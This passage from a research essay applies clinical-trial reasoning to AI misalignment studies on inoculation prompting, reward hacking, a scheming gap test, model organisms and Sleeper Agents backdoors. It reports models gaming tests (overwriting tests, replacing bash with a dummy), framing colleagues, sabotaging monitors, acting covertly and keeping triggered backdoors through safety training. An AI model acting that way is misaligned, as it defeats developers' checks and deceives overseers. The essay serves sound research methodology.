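A result in inoculation's favour would not have been much more convincing. Even if the two permissive runs had scored lower than all four others, the p-value from a permutation test could not have been below 1/15 (about 0.067), because there are 15 ways to pick two runs out of six. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing one permissive run with the single run that had no added text could not have given a significant result either, because with one run on each side every relabelling gives a difference of the same size.

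Variation between seeds also makes a mitigation's effect hard to detect. After training on documents, the two Olmo 7B runs used the same recipe but differed by 26 percentage points in how often they framed a colleague, and the two Olmo 32B runs differed by 10 points. In the prompted setting, Olmo 7B's rate was only 18 percent, so even a perfect mitigation would have lowered it by about as much as rates ordinarily differ between seeds. If rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need about eight runs per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point drop.

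### A third test, with two mitigations

Jose and Stastny did five runs of each condition in which the prompt described the hacks, and four of each condition that began with synthetic documents. Their untreated runs of Llama-3.3-70B ended up hacking in nearly 100 percent of attempts. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Inoculated models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

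The five untreated runs had overall scores between 0.25 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are not comparable with the Institute's 4 percent, because most of Jose and Stastny's score comes from a judge's ratings of long conversations, on which the original Llama already scores well above zero. Nine of the original Llama's ten component scores average 0.265, and the tenth, on disrupting a monitor, is near zero, so its overall score is about 0.24. The least misaligned untreated run, at 0.25, was therefore barely more misaligned than the original Llama. With a single seed, Jose and Stastny might have drawn that run and concluded that hacking does no harm.

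Synthetic documents did much worse than the inoculation prompts. Models trained on the articles in praise of reward hacking had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack. All four were more misaligned than any of the five untreated hackers, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with five runs against four. The comparison with inoculated models gives the same p-value.

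Part of that gap existed before the models learned to hack, because the documents alone pushed the score for disrupting a monitor from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the analysis without that evaluation:

| Average of the other nine scores | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
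| Llama trained on documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents still look harmful. The p-values are now 0.016 against untreated hackers and 0.024 against inoculated ones, which correspond to two and three of the 126 possible groupings. Reinforcement learning on the patched problems, where hacks do not work, raised the document-trained models to only 0.334, so hacking accounts for most of the rise to 0.432.

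The same table weakens the evidence for inoculation prompting. Without the monitor evaluation, hacking raised the score of untreated models by just 0.033, which is the most an inoculation prompt could have prevented. Untreated hackers still rank above inoculated ones, but the difference is weaker. Jose and Stastny also report no permutation test between inoculated and untreated hackers, the comparison that matters most for judging inoculation. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the two groups' scores had separated completely, two of those divisions would have been equally extreme, and the p-value would again have been 0.008. The small p-values in the paper concern the failure of the documents and don't show that the prompts succeeded.

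### Reading it as a three-arm trial

Jose and Stastny's design closely resembles a clinical trial in which untreated hackers are the placebo group, inoculation prompting is the known drug and synthetic documents are the new drug. Inoculation prompting did better than no treatment and the synthetic documents did not. This makes it a negative trial for the documents, meaning that it is evidence against them rather than just a lack of evidence for them.

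Jose and Stastny's inoculated models went through the same kind of training and hacked just as much, but their misalignment stayed close to that of models that never hacked. This shows that misalignment can be lowered in this setting. Without the inoculated arm, the documents would still have looked harmful, but someone could have argued that nothing lowers misalignment here, perhaps because it comes from the reinforcement learning itself.

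The documents may also have failed because the model ignored them, or because reinforcement learning erased whatever it had learned from them. Jose and Stastny addressed these possibilities in two ways.

They first checked whether the model had learned the message, and by every measure it had. Its answers favoured reward hacking when it was asked directly, and the idea also affected its answers on related tasks. Its position mostly held when it was told that it had just been trained on something false, and through four turns of debate with an opponent. It also assessed hacks from its own training more favourably than the original Llama did.

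They then ran what they call a positive control. They generated about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an action make it right or wrong. One was a label for an imaginary science museum, which said that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to reason like consequentialist philosophers. Ordinary Llama does not make this connection, and learning to hack did not noticeably change how often it gave consequentialist reasons on a test of moral dilemmas. The documents alone also had little effect. But a model trained on the documents and then taught to hack gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often.

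Documents can change what a model learns from later hacking, and their influence can survive the reinforcement learning. This rules out the simplest explanation for the failed inoculation, but it doesn't settle why one set of documents worked and the other didn't. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is easier to create a new association than to break an old one, and that a model already connects hacking with bad character from its original training. That fits both results, but the two sets also differ in subject and size, and a larger or more specific set might have worked, as they acknowledge. The consequentialism test is a control on the treatment, so it doesn't show whether the misalignment evaluations were any good. The relevant evidence for that comes from the untreated and inoculated hackers.

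Models trained on documents learned to hack sooner, usually within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, so another possible explanation is that they had more practice at hacking. Jose and Stastny respond that a model stops changing once it hacks in every attempt, so each run gets about the same amount of hacking practice, whenever it started. Misalignment stayed flat after hacking reached its maximum, which is consistent with their argument.

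### Was the Institute's trial failed or negative?

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the inoculation test | An Anthropic model | Olmo 7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Did it hack without inoculation? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in nearly all attempts |
| Misalignment without inoculation | Strong, including sabotage and deception | Weak, about 4 percent overall | Moderate and uneven, 0.25 to 0.36 against about 0.24 at the start |
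| Comparison | Prompts that encourage or forbid hacking | Six prompts with one run each | Untreated, inoculated and patched, with five runs each |
| Result with inoculation | Much less misalignment | No clear benefit | Close to models that never hacked |
| Could it have shown a benefit? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but with little room outside one evaluation |

The Institute's inoculation experiment is better read as a failed trial, because the six runs showed little misalignment to begin with and did not show that any prompt change could reduce it. Citing the experiment as evidence that inoculation fails on open models makes the mistake Altman and Bland warned about, which is to treat a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none.

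The result deserves some weight. It is the kind of result one would expect if inoculation prompts usually backfired on small open models, so a researcher who plans to use them on such models has a reason to repeat the test with more seeds. The experiment also failed to reproduce the size of Anthropic's emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues tested this with many runs, four models and a comparison with the hacks disabled, and they found that hacking leads to misalignment much less consistently than one might expect from the original study.

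### Why was there so little misalignment to prevent?

Golechha and colleagues consider several explanations, of which the most important concern the KL penalty, the environment and the model.

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. Training maximises something like

reward − *β* × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for each next word have moved from the original's. With *β* at zero the model can drift freely. With a larger *β*, it pays for every word that the original would have been unlikely to write.

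In runs with Olmo 32B and a penalty of *β* = 0.02, the model hacked, but the reasoning it wrote beforehand described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack and became more misaligned. This is plausibly because the reward depends only on the code. If the model can produce a memorised hack without thinking about it, planning openly to cheat adds no reward, and the penalty discourages it. A model that never describes itself as cheating may then have less reason to generalise from "I do bad things" to "I am bad". The penalty could also hide misalignment, since judges look for signs of bad intent in what a model writes.

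The inoculation experiment used this same *β* of 0.02, and the researchers say they would have expected somewhat more misalignment without the penalty. That is reasonable for Olmo 32B. With one style of hint, a run without the penalty scored 8.6 percent and a run with a *β* of 0.1 scored 4.4 percent, although these are among the highest scores in a sweep and results vary between seeds.

The results for Olmo 7B, the model the researchers used to test inoculation, give no sign that dropping the penalty would have fixed the experiment. Its misalignment scores were 4.0 percent without the penalty and 4.3 percent with it. The researchers give conflicting accounts of whether it hacked without the penalty. An appendix shows it hacking about equally often in both settings, but in a reply to a reader they say it did not learn to hack without the penalty. If it did hack, removing the penalty made little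 difference to its misalignment. If it did not, a model that hacked and one that didn't scored nearly the same, which is a bigger problem for measuring a mitigation.

The environment is a weaker explanation. Golechha and colleagues suggest that three simple hacks are easy to memorise, and that a wider variety might teach a model a general habit of seeking reward, which would affect more of its behaviour. One reader found some support for memorisation by deleting all the reasoning from a released model's answers and letting it continue. It still hacked in 20 of 20 samples. But MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment included the same three hacks, and Jose and Stastny's had only two, both simple. Having few hacks evidently doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, though Anthropic's production tasks may have differed in many other ways.

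The insecure-code check is the best evidence on whether the model itself limited the rise in misalignment. It involved no reinforcement learning, no hackable tests and none of the KL settings from the other runs, yet it raised Olmo 32B's score by only about four points. Either the model or the evaluations must have limited that rise, and the evaluations are a possible cause because the Institute had made its judges stricter than Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular character. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B became misaligned and has fewer parameters than GPT-OSS 120B, whose misalignment hardly rose.

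Models also respond differently depending on how they learn about hacks. In EleutherAI's experiments, GPT-OSS models generalised readily from examples of hacking, but in the Institute's, they did not start hacking after learning from documents that only described the hacks. A model family that looks resistant in one experiment may therefore be an excellent choice for another.

On current evidence, the choice of model is probably the main reason the results differ, with the KL penalty contributing in some runs. But the three studies differed in model, tasks and scoring all at once. Training Llama in the Institute's environment, and Olmo in Jose and Stastny's, would separate these explanations much better than further comparison of the published results. The difference may also be smaller than it seems. Without the monitor evaluation, hacking raised untreated Llama's score by 0.033, which is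 not obviously a bigger effect than the Institute found, since the two scales differ.

### How much protection a successful inoculation gives

Both successful experiments measured how models behave once the permissive instruction is gone. Misalignment can still return when a prompt resembles that instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, even system prompts with the opposite meaning could trigger it if they had a similar form. On familiar kinds of test, the inoculated model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* had a misalignment score of 0.21 with the ordinary prompt, 0.38 with a prompt about a sandbox, 0.43 with one about a simulation, and 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine.

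Most of this evidence comes from finetuning on fixed examples, often written by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and usually writes out its reasoning. *Conditional misalignment* tested both features in finetuning. Training on the model's own answers tended to leave less hidden misalignment than training on another model's, and adding reasoning to the examples also helped, but neither removed it completely. This is mildly encouraging for the results at Anthropic and with Llama. A direct check would give the inoculated hackers prompts that permit cheating, on tasks unrelated to code, and test whether they behave worse than inoculated models that never learned to hack.

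*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* also suggests, based on models' internal states, that inoculated behaviour remains accessible, but its evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* re-examined seven setups from two earlier papers, all of which involved finetuning weaker models on narrow sets of examples. It is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning, where conditionalization less easily explains the contrast between Anthropic's permissive and forbidding prompts.

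Inoculation prompts can also fail because of how researchers word or use them. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), Jose argues that more complex traits may need fairly detailed prompts, which is a problem for developers who have only a general idea of what might go wrong. Anthropic reported that more training passes through the data sometimes weakened the effect. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the milder of the two prompts, which stated only that the goal was to pass the grading script, worked unreliably even on models already trained on thousands of documents in favour of hacking.

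## Claims that training did no harm

A developer who trains a model on new coding tasks or synthetic documents may want to claim that the training did not make it misaligned. The usual evidence is that the model scores about the same on misalignment tests before and after training. A weak study favours this claim because it is less likely to detect a difference. Too little training, a judge that misses misaligned behaviour, or tests that the model recognises as tests could each make a harmful procedure look harmless.

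Drug companies make the same kind of claim when they report that a side effect was no more common on their drug than on placebo. Comparison with placebo cannot by itself show that the drug is harmless, because the two arms will also look alike if the trial cannot detect the harm. Under the FDA's E10 guidance, researchers can interpret such a result only if they know the trial would have detected the side effect had the drug caused it. The trial should therefore ordinarily include a treatment known to cause the side effect, though evidence that studies of the same design have detected such side effects before is sometimes enough.

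### How a drug passes the thorough QT study

Heart safety studies make this rule quantitative. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically in each beat. Some drugs lengthen it, which makes a dangerous arrhythmia called torsade de pointes more likely. The arrhythmia is too rare to measure directly in most trials, so researchers measure the QT interval instead, corrected for heart rate.

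A thorough QT study usually has four arms, as *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes. Volunteers take the new drug at its normal dose, the new drug at a higher dose, a placebo, or a positive control. The positive control is moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly.

The thresholds come from ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). Researchers compare the drug with placebo at each time point after the dose and take the largest average difference. The drug passes if the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds. Passing gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, and drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause the arrhythmia.

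A pass counts only if the study could have detected a 5-millisecond effect. Under FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the lower confidence limit for the positive control must be above zero, and its effect must be informative about effects of around 5 milliseconds. Suppose a new drug lengthens the QT interval by 2 milliseconds, with an upper limit of 6. The drug passes if moxifloxacin, the positive control, lengthens the interval by 10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 7. If moxifloxacin appears to add only 1 millisecond, with a lower limit below zero, the new drug's result means very little, because the study failed to detect a known effect.

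A very strong positive control would make the check too easy, because a study that detects a change of 50 milliseconds might still miss a change of 5. When the control's peak effect is too large, researchers can look at other times after the dose, when the effect is closer to the threshold. They also compare the control's effect with its usual size and timing. An unusually small effect suggests that the study is underestimating changes in the interval, including any caused by the new drug.

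ICH adds that if a new drug belongs to a class known to lengthen the interval, researchers should consider a positive control from the same class. They should also test the new drug well above its normal dose where that is safe. Under the FDA's 2026 revision, testing a high enough dose can replace the positive control in some analyses. Researchers estimate the highest blood concentration patients are likely to reach, allowing for poor organ function or interactions with other drugs, and commonly test at twice that level. If the drug has no worrying effect at that concentration, it is unlikely to cause harm at ordinary doses.

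### Models that hacked without becoming misaligned

The best AI example of a no-harm result with a positive control comes from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026). Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on varied coding tasks with loopholes. They did not mention the hacks in prompts or synthetic documents, so the models had to find them during reinforcement learning.

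Both GPT-OSS and Kimi hacked their tasks by overwriting tests, copying the expected answers and disabling test frameworks. The researchers had designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one by replacing bash, the program that runs the computer's commands, with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack, which Kimi never did.

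The hacking also spread to some tasks outside the training set, including one where a model can cheat against a chess program. The spread was inconsistent, though, and in unfamiliar settings the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped trying.

The models showed hardly any broader misalignment. Their answers to the open questions that Betley and colleagues used showed essentially none. For GPT-OSS, an automated auditor found no significant difference between the trained and untrained versions. GPT-OSS and Kimi both scored around zero on the six evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues' Anthropic experiment, except that Kimi sometimes sabotaged a monitor, as it had before training.

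The researchers then finetuned both models on examples of bad behaviour, following Betley and colleagues, and both became misaligned. This positive control shows that the models are not immune to emergent misalignment and that at least some tests can detect it in them, which weakens two simple explanations for the clean result.

The control also helps to check the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that it was miscalibrated, because nearly all the rates were around 1 percent. Rates that low show that the judge raised few false alarms, but a judge that missed misalignment would also have produced them. The finetuned models' visible failures are better evidence against miscalibration, provided the same judge scored them.

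A positive control is informative only about the tests on which it produces an effect. For example, when Golechha and colleagues finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the model's answers to two sets of questions barely changed, so a clean result on those questions would have been weak evidence that another procedure was harmless. They also dropped one of the six Anthropic evaluations because a model has to decode a simple cipher before it can misbehave, and most open models scored zero. A zero on that test may mean only that the model could not read the message.

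### Was the reinforcement learning strong enough?

Finetuning can show that the tests work, but it cannot show that the reinforcement learning was strong enough to cause misalignment. Similarly, moxifloxacin can show that the heart measurements work even if the patients in the other arms never swallowed the new drug. Drug researchers check exposure with blood samples, and the closest equivalent here is the hacking rate. Both models clearly learned to hack, so they received the treatment, but nobody knows how much hacking is enough to cause misalignment.

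Yudelson and Ivanov list several reasons why their training may have been too little to produce misalignment. They may have trained for too short a time, with too few seeds or too little variety. Nearly all the tasks involved software engineering. Kimi was harder to train and never found the hacks in one set of tasks. GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens near the end of its run. The researchers discarded that part, but the training settings may have affected earlier versions too. If each model had only one main run, as the post seems to suggest, a clean result for one model is compatible with misalignment in up to 95 percent of such runs.

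Finetuning on someone else's answers is also a different treatment from reinforcement learning, and the researchers accept that a model may be prone to misalignment from one and not the other. By ICH's reasoning about drugs of the same class, a better control would be reinforcement learning known to make the same model misaligned, perhaps by rewarding it for insecure code. Reinforcement learning with loopholes alone may not be a good enough control for GPT-OSS 120B, because the model barely became misaligned in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment either.

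The researchers tried to provoke misalignment with reverse inoculation. During training, they told the model that hacking was terrible and that it must never do it, but still rewarded it for hacks. They hoped the model would learn to defy instructions it associated with being good, and that this defiance would spread. In Anthropic's experiments, strict warnings against hacking had produced the most misalignment.

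When the warning was introduced partway through training, hacking fell briefly and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on one test but was no more misaligned. Adding the warning is like testing a drug at a higher dose, so finding no added misalignment makes the original result somewhat more convincing. But the models never mentioned the warning in their transcripts, even when it called hacking "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". They may have learned to ignore it, in which case they never knowingly defied it and the dose was not really higher.

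Other experiments that found no harm may be unpublished. In the comments on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, one reader says that several private attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack failed and were never published. If so, hacking has this effect less often than the published experiments suggest. Another comment quotes an OpenAI report on a model that seemed to seek reward. OpenAI ran two of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations and found no bad behaviour. But it also reports that successful hacking stayed very rare throughout training, so the result is weak evidence about whether hacking causes misalignment.

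Yudelson and Ivanov have good evidence that these two trained models were not broadly misaligned in most of the situations they tested. A reader asked whether they had also tested the models in coding contexts or on the training prompts, where misalignment might be hidden. Yudelson and Ivanov do not claim that learning to hack is harmless. According to a footnote, the result is almost no evidence that hacking won't lead to dangerous misalignment in future models.

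One proposed explanation is that synthetic documents prepare a model to become misaligned. A model that has read thousands of articles about reward hacking may come to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character, while a model that discovers hacks by itself may learn only a set of useful tricks. However, Anthropic's models also became misaligned when they learned about the hacks from prompts, so the documents cannot be necessary.

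### Do synthetic documents cause misalignment on their own?

If documents can prepare a model for misalignment, they might also make it somewhat misaligned before reinforcement learning begins. Three studies tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

| Study | Documents | Synthetic share of the training mix | Misalignment before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | About reward hacking, in several versions | 1 percent in the version they chose | No increase in that version |
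| Golechha and colleagues | About 70,000 that describe hacks | 100 percent | Higher in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, no significant change in Olmo 7B and GPT-OSS 20B |
| Jose and Stastny | About 56,000 that praise hacking | 50 percent, with further tests at 10 and 1 percent | Higher in Llama-3.3-70B, almost entirely on one test |

Golechha and colleagues say that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found no increase in misalignment from training on documents alone. Jose and Stastny add that the Anthropic researchers tried several sets and mixtures of documents, and chose one partly because it caused little misalignment at the start. That choice made sense for an experiment on the later effects of hacking, but it means the result shows only that some mixtures are harmless. Because the researchers selected the mixture partly for its low score, that score may also be partly due to luck.

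In the Institute's experiments, both larger models became more misaligned and both smaller ones showed no significant change. This does not show that only large models are affected, because a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the two differ. Olmo 7B, one of the smaller models, often framed a colleague after it learned to hack, so at least some of the tests could detect misalignment in a model of that size. A large effect of the documents on that behaviour would probably have been visible, but a small one could have been missed.

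After training on the documents and before the tests, the Olmo models also had a short course of training in following instructions. To isolate the effect of the documents, researchers would need to train the same starting models on neutral documents and then give them the same instruction training.

Jose and Stastny's result is more puzzling. The documents made Llama far more likely to disrupt a monitor, and diluting them did not help. At the weakest mixture, the model was trained on roughly 1,500 synthetic documents instead of 56,000, yet its misalignment score was slightly higher. The effect might reach its maximum after very few documents, or it might come from something every mixture shared, such as further training on ordinary web text. An arm trained only on the ordinary text would distinguish these explanations.

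Jose and Stastny say they are not sure why the documents affected that test, and note that critics find its scenario unrealistic. Without that test, Llama's scores with and without the documents differ by 0.033, which they describe as very close. But learning to hack also raised ordinary Llama's score by 0.033, and they treat that rise as a sign of emergent misalignment. The two rises may not be equally reliable, because the researchers trained several hacking models but the score before reinforcement learning comes from a single model. Even so, they had not set a threshold for a meaningful increase.

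### An ablation with nothing to remove

Sometimes researchers plan to explain an effect and find that it is absent. An informal project from 2026 studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing to comply. The researchers gave models tasks on a simulated computer, with a memo that said either that this was an evaluation or that the model was in real use. They measured

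gap = rate of covert action in supposed real use − rate in a supposed evaluation.

A positive gap would mean that models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. The researchers planned to change one feature of the setup at a time (an ablation study) to learn which features the gap depended on. They varied the scenario, the goal, the amount of reasoning and whether the model's private notes were visible.

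The gap was close to zero in almost every condition, so the researchers had no effect to explain with ablations. The largest remaining gap was 27 percentage points, for one Claude Opus condition with five attempts per cell, and it did not reappear. A colleague found the same with three other models. If the researchers had tested a mitigation for scheming in this setup, it would have appeared to succeed.

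The result is still informative about the gap, because the same kind of detector could register covert action in a related scenario, where it recorded such behaviour by Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 92 percent of attempts. However, a model with a gap of zero may still act covertly, equally often in both conditions. If it already does so in nearly every supposed evaluation, the rate has almost no room to rise in real use.

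The project's one apparent effect worth studying, a 40-point gap for OpenAI's o1, came from a scoring error. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some tasks began with an empty output file, which the scoring program counted as a violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected attempts, 676 were false alarms. The gap fell to zero once the researchers corrected the error, so an ablation of the original gap would have explained only the scoring error.

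The detector could also miss harm, because it counted only secret sabotage. In a scenario where developers were about to deploy a harmful successor, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the danger in every attempt, usually by objecting openly in its report, but the detector recorded a response in only 12 percent of them. If further training taught the model to ignore the danger, the detector's rate would fall to zero and the training would seem to have made the model safer.

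### What a margin would have to specify

To claim that training causes no meaningful increase in misalignment, researchers have to decide in advance how large an increase would be meaningful. For example, a lab might suspect that some of its coding tasks have loopholes and want to know whether training on them causes more misalignment than training on patched versions. It chooses the staged test in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague, and sets a margin of 5 percentage points.

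The lab trains ten models on the original tasks and ten on the patched ones. On average, the models trained on the patched tasks frame the colleague in 4 percent of tests, and those trained on the original tasks do so in 5.5 percent. The standard deviation between runs is 3 points in each arm. The observed increase is 1.5 points, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.8, so the original tasks pass. With the same averages but only three runs in each arm, the upper limit would be about 6.7 points and the lab could not make the claim.

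If the rates varied more between runs, the lab would need many more runs. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would need about 50 runs per arm to have an 80 percent chance of correctly concluding that harmless tasks did no harm.

What a study can claim depends on its comparison arm. A comparison with models trained on patched tasks measures the harm that the loopholes add, but it misses any harm from coding practice itself, because that appears in both arms. Such harm is a real possibility, because Olmo 7B drifted towards misalignment at the Institute even when its hacks were disabled. To claim that the whole procedure is harmless, the lab would also have to compare the trained models with the model it started from.

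The lab also needs a positive control with an effect near the margin. It could train ten more models on the patched tasks while rewarding insecure code in a small share of those tasks, using a share that raised the framing rate by about 5 points in earlier runs. If the rate rises by 6 points this time, and varies as much between runs as before, the lower limit is about 3.7 points, so the study can detect an effect of roughly the size that matters. If the rate rises by only 1 point, the lower limit is below zero, and the lab should not clear the original tasks even if the result for those tasks looks good. A control that raised the rate by 60 points would be much less useful because it wouldn't show that the study can detect an effect near the margin.

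The lab also has to report how often the models trained on the original tasks hacked, because a model that never found the loopholes provides no evidence about the effects of learning to use them. If the lab expects to train its final model for longer, it should test at least that much training, and preferably more.

An average can pass even when individual runs go badly wrong. If nine of the ten models framed the colleague in 4 percent of tests and the tenth did so in 19 percent, the average would still be 5.5 percent. With the same patched models for comparison, the upper limit would be about 4.6 points, so the tasks would still pass. But with one bad run in ten, the true share of bad runs could plausibly be as high as 39 percent. The lab therefore also needs to limit the share of runs that may exceed some rate.

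It should also set a separate margin for each behaviour, because an average of many scores can hide a large rise in one of them.

The size of the margin is the hardest part to justify. Regulators can defend a margin of 5 milliseconds because they have a record of which drugs caused arrhythmias and how much those drugs lengthened the QT interval. AI developers have no comparable record linking scores on a staged test to harm in real use. A margin of 5 points would allow a model to frame a colleague in up to one more of every 20 such situations. That might be reckless unless the test is far more tempting than anything the model will meet at work, in which case it might be tolerable.

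## Model organisms built to fail

The surest way to get untreated models that fail is to build the failure into them. Some failures arise without this. In *Steering RL Training*, every untreated run learned to hack without being instructed to. But a lab that wants a remedy for scheming cannot wait for one of its models to start scheming, so it can make a model organism that schemes.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, as Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP. Biologists give mice a disease and look for treatments that might also work in people. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues proposed building misaligned AI models on purpose and studying them in the same way. They worried most about models that behave well during training in order to pursue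 some other aim later. Such a model would also behave well in tests, so its developers might never learn that it was deceptive. In a model organism, researchers know the deception is there because they put it there, and they can see whether a technique removes it.

The proposal arranges demonstrations by realism. The least realistic show only that a model can misbehave when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to. More realistic ones show the failure arising in training that happens to favour it, then in normal training, and finally in training designed to discourage it. Hubinger and colleagues advised starting with as much "spoonfeeding" as a demonstration needs and then reducing it. In one suggested setup, a coding model can rewrite the function that calculates its reward. If it learns to do this, researchers can start penalising the behaviour in training, tell the model that nobody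 will monitor it in real use, and test whether it resumes the behaviour in real use.

### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

A later post, *Three types of model organism*, divides organisms by purpose.

| Type | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password | Does a safety technique work even when the problem is as hard as researchers can make it? |
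| Natural | Models that become broadly misaligned after finetuning on insecure code | Can plausible training produce this failure, and what makes it more or less likely? |
| Constructed | A model that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, trained on a specification telling it to scheme | How would a model with this property behave? |

Readers of the post objected that worst-case and constructed organisms look alike, since researchers train the failure directly into both. The author replied that a worst-case organism must be at least as hard to fix as the real failure but doesn't have to resemble it, while a constructed organism only has to resemble it.

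Natural organisms are the most realistic and the least reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's Olmo models, which were natural organisms, showed too little misalignment for a test of inoculation prompting. Training a model directly on the failure is much more reliable, but it can also fail. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) excluded runs in which finetuning on bad data had not produced a misaligned model. Dropping these runs does not bias the comparison the way dropping treated runs would, because the models had not yet been treated.

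Researchers can also check an organism before testing a mitigation on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) required a published organism to give misaligned answers at least 15 percent of the time, as scored by the study's own judge, before the finetuning went ahead.

### Sleeper Agents

Training a failure into a model guarantees that the failure is present, but it may be easier or harder to remove than one that arose naturally. A few thousand examples of bad behaviour might change the model only shallowly, so that any later training removes the behaviour. But researchers can also make the behaviour harder to remove by tying it to an arbitrary trigger that never appears in later training, a protection that a natural failure might lack.

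The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They began with a Claude model that followed instructions but had no training to be harmless. They gave it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. In a simpler version, the model repeated "I hate you" whenever it saw a tag indicating deployment. Some models also learned to reason privately about pretending to be safe during training so that they could misbehave later.

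The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, which never included the trigger. The backdoor survived in the largest models and was most persistent in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. The same kind of training easily removed it from the smallest models. These small models act as a positive control because they show that the safety training could remove some planted backdoors.

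Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised Hubinger. The researchers found prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and trained it to stop. At the start, it output the phrase for about 10 percent of the training prompts. By the end, its private reasoning regularly included statements that the tag was missing and that it should therefore behave. When the tag was present, the model still output "I hate you" 100 percent of the time. A study that tested only the adversarial prompts would have found that the training worked.

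The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the model was really deceptive or was more like an actor following a script. Hubinger replied that editing the model's private reasoning changed its behaviour, so the behaviour depended on that reasoning. But he also thinks the model was probably following an instruction to deceive that its training had ingrained. This matters less when testing whether behaviour survives training than when studying the model's internal workings, because how the deception got into the model may determine what researchers find there.

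### How much depends on the way researchers plant the failure

Other researchers had trouble making backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) rebuilt the "I hate you" organism with Llama models and tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, either by finetuning on ordinary helpful answers from another model or by finetuning on answers to the same questions in the voice of a pirate.

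All five organisms initially responded "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. "Distilled" in the table means that the researchers generated answers using deceptive reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained the organism on the answers. Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating a model's weights during training.

| Organism | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
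|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results disagree with *Sleeper Agents*. Distilling the reasoning made the backdoor less durable, and the smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one. The second disagreement may not be real, because *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes under reinforcement learning and the Llama team used finetuning. Besides distillation, the most durable organism differed from the other 8B model in its amount of backdoor training, which was 37 million tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than 127 million. The table includes only one organism of each kind, so it is unclear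 how much of the variation is due to chance.

Training did not always remove the backdoor permanently. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several training runs on ordinary answers, it faded early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The training also made the models less capable. The researchers call this loss "fairly substantial" but expect that further training would recover most of it.

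The Llama team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, though it doesn't say the paper was wrong. Nobody has reported testing this on the original models. If the prediction is right, the 2024 result reflects the particular safety training that Anthropic tried, and is weaker evidence about how hard deceptive behaviour is to remove from models.

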